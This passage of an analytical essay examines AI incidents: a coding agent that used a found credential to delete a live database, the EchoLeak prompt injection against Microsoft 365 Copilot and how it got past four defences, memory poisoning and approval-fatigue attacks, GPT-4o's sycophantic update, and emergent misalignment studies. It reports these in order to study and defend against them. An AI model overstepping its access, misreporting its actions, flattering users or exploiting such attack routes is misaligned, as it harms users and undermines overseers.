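The last row is the most debatable, since employees also ignore instructions. The agent also went against the purpose of the rule it later cited, but arguably not its wording. The rule forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands", and deleting a storage volume is not a command in git, a program for tracking versions of code. The practice of using a written request as a safety barrier came with the agent. Unlike a permission limit, a request makes an action less likely but not impossible. Crane says much the same when he calls such prompts "advisory, not enforcing".

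Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard because a person might click the wrong thing. The lack of a delay in the API is easier to understand because a program calling it was normally a script, which would delete a volume only if its author had told it to. An agent uses the same API but chooses its actions as it goes along, as a person does. Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop". But the missing delay was already a risk before agents, since a script with a bug or an intruder who found the token could have done the same damage.

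Crane wants a confirmation step for destructive commands. Several commenters on Hacker News objected that an agent asked "are you sure?" through an API would simply answer yes. Crane's proposal partly meets this objection because it requires approval that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person. A 48-hour delay doesn't depend on anyone's judgment at the moment of deletion. It only requires someone to notice the deletion in time, and a company notices very quickly when its live database is gone.

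The delay is probably the best single change by the repair test. It would have prevented this loss, and it would also protect against the buggy script and the tired engineer. Backups on separate storage would do nearly as well and also protect against hardware failure, though restoring them takes time. A better-behaved model would have prevented the deletion, but everyone else with the token could still have run the same command.

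The incident databases differ in how much of this they record. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions the token's broad scope. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" and doesn't mention the token's scope or where the backups were.

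### Would a junior engineer have gone looking for a token?

A junior engineer might need to fix something in the staging environment before going home, only to have the system reject their credential. Many would search the project's files for one that works, and they may not think a token in the company's own code is off limits. They might also mistake a live volume for a test one. One Hacker News commenter was certain that a human could have made this mistake, while another thought it unlikely. They may both be right, since the mistake could be possible but unlikely.

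The engineer has reasons to stop that the agent lacks. They could lose their job, and they probably know a colleague who can supply the right credential. Searching every file would also take them a long time, whereas an agent can do it in seconds. Abdelwahab adds that people know production and staging mean different things even when an API treats them alike, which is true of most people most of the time.

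Anthropic had already seen Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using, behave this way. The model's system card, a February 2026 report on its testing, describes a case in which Anthropic asked it to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. The model searched for a token, found one, identified it as another user's, and used it anyway. An automated monitor that checked about 10 percent of the model's actions during Anthropic's internal coding work found "occasional" incidents of this sort, but Anthropic gives no rate. In a separate evaluation of more than 100 realistic coding scenarios, the model was more cautious than its predecessor about destructive actions, including deleting data volumes.

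Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, provide some of the best figures on frequency. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off partway, and had a second model continue it by simulating the user and the computer. In one scenario, the agent's credential fails while a colleague's valid one is in a nearby file. The three models tested used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. In some runs the agent never came across that credential, so the rate among agents that did must be higher. The study has no human comparison group, and none of the three models was a Claude model.

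In a second scenario, which tested written rules, the models got around a file's write protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. After Lim and Neo added an explicit rule against this to the project's instructions, two models stopped completely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still did it 13 times. A clear rule evidently helps, but nobody should rely on it alone.

The rate also depends on the software around the model. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless tasks and counted how often they did something outside the task's scope. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7 percent of runs inside the coding tool Claude Code but in 1.1 percent inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Any comparison between AI and people would have to specify which product the AI was running in.

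An experiment could settle the question by giving engineers and agents the same blocked tasks, with a working credential of unclear ownership within reach. It would measure how often each group searches for a credential, how often they use one they find, and how often something irreversible follows. If engineers misused the credential in 1 percent of tasks and agents in 4 percent, the study would need roughly 400 tasks per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large company could do this more cheaply by checking its own logs for how often staff and agents use a token for something other than its purpose. Similar rates would mean that agents are repeating a habit engineers already had. A much higher rate for agents would point to something in their training, since developers reward models for finishing tasks.

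### Why the agent's "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. It answered that it had guessed instead of checking, had run a destructive action without being asked, and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presents this answer as an admission, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating such details with skepticism.

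A language model generates an answer from the text in its context. When the agent wrote its confession, that text would have included the rules, the record of the session and a question from a user whose data had just been deleted. A list of broken rules is a natural reply to that text, whatever process led to the deletion. One could test this by giving the same transcript to a different model and asking it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If it wrote much the same confession, the original would add no evidence beyond the transcript.

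Some parts of the confession can be checked against other sources. Crane compared the rules it cites with Cursor's published wording and his own project's rules, and found them consistent. Railway has a record of the command. But the statement that the agent *guessed* the deletion would affect only staging is about what came before the command, and the best evidence for it would be any reasoning the model wrote out at the time. Crane's post includes none, so the "guess" in the table rests on the weakest evidence of the seven links.

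The confession also leaves out the search for a token, one of the most important steps that led to the deletion. An investigator would also need to check the confession's factual statements against logs. When Anthropic reviewed transcripts from the training of Opus 4.6, it found cases in which the model misreported what a tool had returned or claimed to have used tools it had never called.

### Replit and later deletions

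In July 2025, nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent made by Replit, a company whose customers build and host software with AI, destroyed more than 1,200 records in a customer's live database. Qu and colleagues cite both deletions as reasons for their study. The developer blog post *AI Agent Guardrails That Work*, by danilchenko, adds that the Replit deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The two incidents involved different hosts and must have involved different models, since Opus 4.6 did not exist in July 2025, but in both an agent could irreversibly delete live data.

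Newer models have also deleted users' data. Antipov (2026) reported in July, in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups saved only part of the data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleted users' home directories in "a handful" of cases when users had given it full access without a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what a program can reach. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that GPT-5.6 is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended.

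These cases show that the missing controls are common, but not how often agents delete things. Reporters cover the agent that wipes a database, not the thousands that had the same access and did no harm. Engineers who delete a database by hand seldom make the news either. The blog post concludes that each wipe came from "a missing structural piece, not a missing capability". That fits PocketOS, where the missing pieces were a delay and a separate backup, but it understates the model's role. The same Sonnet model produced very different results in OpenHands and Claude Code, but within Claude Code it overstepped more than twice as often as two other models.

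## Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike the coding agent's deletion of PocketOS's database, which nobody intended, a prompt injection attack is deliberate. The attacker tries to misuse an AI system by hiding instructions in text that it will read. A well-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs.

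### What Aim Labs showed

When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the material that the employee can open, including emails, chats and shared files. It passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Outsiders can add to the material Copilot searches, because anyone can email the employee.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, got data out using an email that contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee who received the email later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information and put it into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information to an outside server. The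 employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links, and a browser rule that allowed images only from approved addresses. Copilot also normally cited its sources, which might have exposed the email. The researchers got around all four. The browser rule failed because one approved address belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched content from elsewhere on request.

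The researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot and told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft tried a fix in April, found related problems in May, and finished the repair before Aim published on June 11. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said five months was "on the (very) high side" for a fix. He said it took time to bring in the right teams at Microsoft and explain a type of flaw they had not dealt with before.

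Microsoft said that no customers were affected, and Aim knew of none. Microsoft's advisory classed the flaw as "AI command injection" and said that nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft is probably right that nobody was affected, but the evidence is mostly its own records. A victim would have seen nothing odd, and there seems to be no public account of how Microsoft checked.

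Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral (2025) say in *EchoLeak*, a case study based on public sources, that Copilot now strips certain links and images from incoming outside content. They also say Microsoft reportedly lets customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some contexts. These changes close the route the researchers used and make some injections less likely to reach the model, but the model can still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

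Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products" (Willison, 2025). These attacks all require an assistant that has access to private data, reads an attacker's text, and has some way to send data out. Companies as well as researchers use prompt injection. Microsoft has found 31 companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make people's assistants remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The hijacking of Binance's AI tool may have been a more serious case.

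### The confused deputy and SQL injection

Computer security has had a name for this kind of trick since 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics in a file in a protected folder, so engineers had given it permission to write in that folder. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the system let it overwrite the billing records.

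The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties, the company and the user, and it had no way to specify to the system whose authority to apply. Hardy points out that the code for the debugging output was correct when someone wrote it and became wrong when engineers gave the compiler the extra permission.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. If users must give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, a user with no right to the billing file cannot pass that file to the compiler.

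Copilot closely fits the confused deputy pattern, because it used an employee's authority to read files on behalf of a stranger who had none. Ravia compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's permissions, no matter who starts it. Reddy and Gujral match each step of the attack to at least one standard category of web security weakness, such as excess privilege or poor logging. The Microsoft service that fetched outside content was also a confused deputy, though it contained no AI. If that service was older than Copilot, a real theft by this route would have depended on both a new mechanism that brought the instructions in and an old weakness that let the data out.

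The other old parallel is SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. Suppose a library's website searches for an author by inserting whatever the visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, perhaps to make it return every borrower's address. Attackers used this trick on websites for years.

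Websites can prevent SQL injection with parameterized queries. The site first sends the command with a blank where the name should go, and the database interprets the command. The site then supplies the name. Because the database has already interpreted the command, it treats anything in the blank as a name to look up, even if it is valid SQL.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, group prompt injection with SQL injection, buffer overflows and cross-site scripting. In each, an attacker's data travels through the same channel as the system's commands. They add an example from before digital networks, when telephone exchanges sent control tones down the same line as the caller's voice, so callers could forge the tones. Where engineers solved the problem, a structure that kept data and commands apart mattered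 more than better recognition of bad input.

### Why the SQL fix does not carry over

In December 2025, the UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, warned against this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter asks a model to score a candidate's CV, the request and the CV arrive in the same sequence, along with any instructions the candidate has hidden in the CV.

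Developers can mark the CV as data. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique, for example, puts special characters around or throughout outside text, or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow any instructions in that text. Microsoft (2025) calls such measures "probabilistic" because they make an attack less likely to work but don't rule it out. The model has to interpret the marks as more text, whereas a database always treats whatever fills the blank in a parameterized query as data.

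Narisetty and colleagues call prompt injection old, and David C warns against treating it as old, but they largely agree on the facts. Both accept that confusing data with commands is a familiar problem and that the usual fix is missing. In the strict sense of "new", the mechanism is new because it depends on how models process input.

Copilot is harder to compare with people than with databases, and email fraud is a partial precedent that is weaker than it first seems. A fraudster can email a human assistant, pose as the boss and ask for confidential files, and sometimes the assistant will send them. The EchoLeak email similarly got past the classifier because it read like a request to its human recipient. But an assistant who falls for fraud is usually wrong about who sent the email or whether the request is proper. If a colleague asked for a project summary, very few assistants would find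 an unrelated email from a stranger, treat its contents as part of the colleague's request, and leave the stranger out of the summary.

David C thinks that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. The fact that a model only predicts tokens does not prove this, because people have no built-in parser for separating instructions from data either, and training might make a model's errors very rare. Stronger evidence comes from a study by Nasr and others, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, of 12 published defences. Most had reported attack success near zero, but attackers who could study a defence and adapt to it succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

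Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks, where attackers succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 percent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once more than 99 percent of the time, so some targets evidently resist much longer than others. But a stranger can send a hundred emails almost for free, and a company would not accept a lock that most people could open within a hundred tries.

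David C therefore prefers Hardy's confused deputy comparison to the one with SQL injection, but he modifies it. Unlike a classical confused deputy, which can be repaired, he considers a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to limit what a confused model can do, and to leave language models out of any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. He notes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built on databases without protecting them. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add AI to most of their applications.

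### Designs that limit what untrusted text can do

In an online discussion that David C quotes, Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. For example, a model that has just read a stranger's email should not be able to read company files that the stranger may not read. Although prompt injection is a new mechanism, this way of containing it is close to Kenneth Biba's integrity model from the 1970s, under which a program that reads untrustworthy data loses the right to change trustworthy data. Biba wanted to keep data accurate, while the newer rule also protects secrets.

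The rule would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also block some legitimate requests. To tell an employee whether a supplier's offer fits the project budget, Copilot has to read the supplier's email and the budget together.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is meant to keep more of this usefulness. A model writes a plan from the user's request before it reads any outside text. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action. An email can therefore supply a price for a report but cannot add a step that sends the report to a stranger. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test while under attack, and no injection of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. An undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL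 also used nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

A plan fixed in advance breaks when something unexpected happens. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) point out that even a missing program can force a coding agent to change its plan. The information it needs for the new plan often comes from outside, so an attacker can again influence the plan. The usual test rarely exposes this problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan or permissions. Xiang and colleagues would let a second model approve such changes, but would show it only a short, structured description of each one, to leave an attacker little room to insert instructions.

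They also note that no design fully prevents a coding agent from installing a malicious package that a web page recommends and that looks relevant to its task. This may be an honest mistake about the task. People often follow troubleshooting advice from the internet without checking it and make the same mistake, so this part of the problem is old under the substitution test.

Most of the reported results for these designs come from tests against fixed sets of attacks, the same method that made the 12 earlier defences look stronger than they were. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against rules, with an attack written specifically to get past it. Progent cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent, and the tailored attack did no better, succeeding 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging, since fixed rules should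 be harder to manipulate than a model. But they used only one small model and one handwritten attack template, and a determined attacker would try many templates.

A security proof would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) offers a criterion for such a proof. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same checks but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more through an injection than the twin would reveal. Suppose a manager asks an agent to email a candidate the salary on offer. The twin would reveal that salary too, so disclosing it does not count against the agent. But the agent fails if an injected instruction lets the candidate tell whether a colleague earns $50,000 or $60,000.

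This is a mathematical version of the substitution test, and it isolates the AI's contribution. It also shows that fixing injection would leave some failures in place. If the manager's own request sends a salary to the wrong person, the twin makes the same mistake and the agent passes. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about websites, which still had to work out who should have access to what after they adopted parameterized queries.

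Copilot's customers also have the older problem of overly broad file access. Ravia believes that no setting would have prevented EchoLeak, but Microsoft lets administrators mark sensitive files so that Copilot cannot use them. The flaw was Microsoft's, but the potential damage depended partly on how well each customer had restricted access to its files. A company that had let every employee open the payroll folder for ten years stood to lose more than one that had not.

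### What "existing" means in Microsoft's taxonomy

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), which lists 27 ways AI agents fail, based on the team's own tests and on interviews with outside developers. It labels 10 of them "novel" and 17 "existing".

As Microsoft defines the terms, a novel failure is unique to agents, and an existing one has already appeared in other AI systems. This suits an engineer who has built chatbots and is about to build an agent. Someone who wants to know which failures an organization could have had before it used any AI needs a different baseline, and some labels then change:

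| Failure mode | Microsoft's label | Compared with the time before AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection through outside content | Existing | New | Chatbots had it before agents did, but people and ordinary software have only partial counterparts |
| Organizational knowledge loss | Novel | Old | A company that hands a job to a contractor can also forget how to do it |
| Agent impersonation | Novel | Old | Intruders have long given a malicious program the name of a trusted one |

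In Microsoft's example of knowledge loss, a company lets agents keep its financial records. The agents' supplier then goes out of business, and nobody left at the company knows how to produce the accounts. The same thing could happen if the company relied on an outside bookkeeping firm.

Other entries keep the label "existing" for a different reason. Microsoft calls incorrect permissions an existing failure because earlier AI systems had them, but Tymshare's compiler, which was not an AI system, had them in the 1970s. The label is most likely to mislead when applied to prompt injection, because a manager who reads "existing" as "old" may assume that the security department already has a control for the attack.

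Microsoft revised the list in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven categories:

- tampering with the plugins and tool descriptions that agents rely on
- redirecting an agent's goal with instructions that look like part of its task
- one agent claiming false authority over another
- images or screen elements that carry instructions for agents operating a computer
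- planting material early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools
- agents revealing how they work inside

These are also mixtures of old and new. Microsoft likens false claims of authority between agents to the confused deputy problem, except that ordinary language causes the confusion. Attackers tampered with software suppliers long before AI, but they had to change code, whereas now adding a sentence to a tool's description can be enough. Revealing internal details is the oldest of the seven, since intruders have long used what error messages give away.

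### When a person has to approve

The revision draws on twelve months of red-team attacks on agents already in use. Prompt injection through outside content was the most reliable way to gain access. The red team often combined it with memory poisoning, in which an injected instruction gets into the notes an agent keeps between sessions and affects its work long afterwards.

Bryan and colleagues had already tested memory poisoning on an email assistant. They sent it one email with a planted instruction to forward messages on a certain subject to an outsider, then ten ordinary emails on that subject. The assistant forwarded 4 of the 10. In the other cases, it had not checked its memory. When they told it to check its memory before each reply, the forwarding rate rose above 80 percent.

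The red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. Many agents must ask a person before they do something risky. Some attacks flooded the person with requests until the person stopped reading them. Others took advantage of agents that did not ask every time, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several tests, an outside input led to serious results, such as stolen data, and the agent did not ask anyone for approval after it had started.

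Microsoft reports "very high frequency" for these bypasses but gives no counts, and its red team was looking for weaknesses, so the findings do not show how often approval fails in ordinary use. They fit what happened to Uber's operators, who also had to stay alert to a system that rarely needed them. Bryan and colleagues cite a similar, older attack, in which thieves who have a password send its owner repeated login requests until the owner approves one. Tired approvers are an old defect, and agents make it worse by producing more requests.

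In July 2025, Microsoft had written that user approval "can nevertheless be a very effective mitigation", giving the example of an email that Copilot drafts and the user sends. The two statements are compatible, because that user can read the whole email and has a reason to, since it will go out under their name. But someone who approves an agent's fortieth request of the day may see only the agent's own description of the proposed action, and an attacker may have influenced that description.

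Microsoft now recommends building the approval message from the actual command instead of the agent's description, and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo. It also recommends that fixed rules, rather than the model, determine when an agent needs approval. None of these measures would have helped against EchoLeak, because Copilot loaded images without requesting approval.

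## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT began telling users that their bad ideas were good ones. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It came from the way OpenAI had trained an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. No attacker was involved, whereas EchoLeak depended on one who hid instructions in an email.

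### The release and the withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

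Some of the replies were merely silly. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a more dangerous case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

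It is hard to say whether the update injured anyone. The users in both examples were testing the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But the reporters do not link these cases to this update, and some of the conversations began before it.

The withdrawal also changed less than it seemed to. OpenAI described the restored version, a late-March update that staff called GG, as more balanced. But GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, said had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. In August, OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5.

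### How approval became flattery

OpenAI first trains a chat model to imitate good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how heavily it weights each one.

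The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains that raters typically prefer polite and validating answers, even when the question is factual. Training a model to maximize its expected rating therefore pushes it towards agreement. People also rate an answer long before they know how good it was. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant can press thumbs-up at once, but may need a year to find out that it wasn't. OpenAI wrote in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

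Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem. In the second account, OpenAI says the ratings were probably not the only cause. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

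OpenAI has not published the signal weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. User approval starts with 30 percent of the total weight, and two separate changes each add 15 percentage points.

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
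| 30% (before the update) | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 45% (either change alone) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 60% (both changes) | 0.68 | 0.74 |

If an engineer tests the two changes separately, the frank answer scores higher than the flattering one each time, and the flattering answer scores higher only when they are combined.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI checked the update in several ways. Automated "offline" evaluations covered skills such as maths, coding and chat. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check".

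The offline results looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the version known as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI launched HH because users had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

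Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion took place outside the formal test. Even so, managers who knew of the channel had a more specific warning than a vague feeling.

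The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked. HH differed from GG in several ways at once, so the A/B test could not show whether people came back for the flattery or for something else, such as better memory. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people simply want more flattery. In its experiment, 1,500 participants made economic decisions, many of them after talking to a chatbot. Participants rated a version instructed to be more sycophantic less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, which was already sycophantic. The differences were tiny, at 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale, and people may want something different from a chatbot when they describe a quarrel with a friend. Still, there seems to be a limit to how much flattery users want, and the complaints suggest that HH exceeded it for many people.

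Averages can also hide rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI has not said how many people its test included, but a test on 10,000 people would include about seven such users. Even if the new version had badly affected all seven, the average would hardly have moved.

OpenAI could have postponed the launch long enough to write a test for the behaviour that bothered its expert testers. In its defence, expert testers must sometimes be wrong, and a company that let every vague objection stop a launch would release very little. OpenAI has published nothing on how often its testers' earlier hunches were right.

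Coca-Cola made a similar mistake in 1985. In blind taste tests with almost 200,000 people, a majority preferred a new recipe, but some focus group participants were angry at the idea of losing the old one. The company replaced the old drink anyway and brought it back 79 days later. The taste tests measured which drink people preferred by the sip, but the company needed to know how they would feel when they could no longer buy the old one.

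The space shuttle *Challenger* is a much graver case. In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching in cold weather because the rubber seals might fail. The engineer Roger Boisjoly later testified that he had been unable to put a number on his concern when asked. Managers overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died. The favourable number in this case was the 24 earlier flights that had returned safely, which were weak evidence about a launch in unusual cold. In effect, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

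OpenAI's promised changes shift this burden of proof. The company said it would treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers to give direct feedback.

The commercial pressure remained, however. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Safety warnings also failed for reasons other than metrics. After a study found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, safety researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks from very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study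 was too small and poorly designed, and the idea was set aside for months.

### A new mechanism or a larger scale

Nobody at OpenAI wrote the flattery into the model, but that doesn't make it a new kind of failure, because sales commissions can also lead to flattery that nobody planned. If a shop pays its staff by the sale, some of them will find that praising a customer's taste brings in money, and others will copy them.

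Recommendation feeds have had the same problem. Starting in 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave each emoji reaction, including the angry face, the weight of five likes. The company's researchers later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Because feeds also rely on machine learning, this example shows only that the problem is older than chatbots, while the earlier example of the sales staff shows that it is older than AI.

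The basic mechanism, in which rewarding approval produces flattery, is old. By the substitution test, a human adviser whose pay depended on thumbs-up ratings would probably flatter people too. But most advisers would still refuse to celebrate a client's hunger pangs, because they care about more than their pay. GPT-4o's restraint depended on its training, and the update had weakened the relevant part.

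The scale is new. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and the update reached the whole service within two days. Bad habits spread through a sales force more slowly and unevenly, so a manager has time to notice that one branch has a problem. OpenAI could also undo the change in about a day, and no company could correct a sales force that quickly.

The history test gives a mixed result. Like Uber's self-driving group, OpenAI had never operated without AI, so its release process could not be older than its use of AI. But the weakness in that process was older than the April model. GG had apparently gone through much the same checks in March, and Altman later included it among the versions that were too sycophantic. If the April model counts as the AI system, the episode was a joint failure. A sycophancy test would have been the most direct fix, but letting expert testers delay a launch might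 also catch problems that nobody has thought to measure.

### When narrow training spreads

Rewarding approval is an obvious way to get flattery, but training can also change a model in ways that have no obvious connection to the training data. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, which the researchers called emergent misalignment.

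OpenAI's researchers reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o on incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone asked the car-maintenance version for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Versions trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

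Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a different model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it too became more broadly misaligned. This experiment is closer to the April update because a reward is only a score and contains no examples of bad behaviour to copy.

To find out why the effects of the training spread, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after it. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Apparently the easiest way for the model to learn to give bad advice was to act more like a bad character, which affected its answers on every subject.

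This mechanism is new in the strict sense, because it has no close counterpart in people or ordinary software. A mechanic who habitually gives bad advice about brakes does not start recommending bank robbery, and a faulty brake calculator does not start producing faulty legal advice.

The effect has limits. Wang and colleagues trained their models mostly on synthetic bad advice. When they used data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the misalignment is uneven across questions. A model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which of its answers will go wrong, so developers may be able to assess some of the risk in advance.

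How easily such misalignment can be removed is less certain. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained another model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and at first 40 safe examples seemed to be enough. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. They worked with a different model, so Wang and colleagues' result may still hold, but a company should not count on repairing a model this quickly.

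Sycophancy can also spread through data that looks harmless. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the models used to write these answers can pass their sycophancy to the model being trained, even when the pairs seem neutral. The experiments covered only small models answering factual multiple-choice questions. If the same happens with larger models, a developer could find no flattery in the training data and still end up with a flattering model.

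### How much current models flatter

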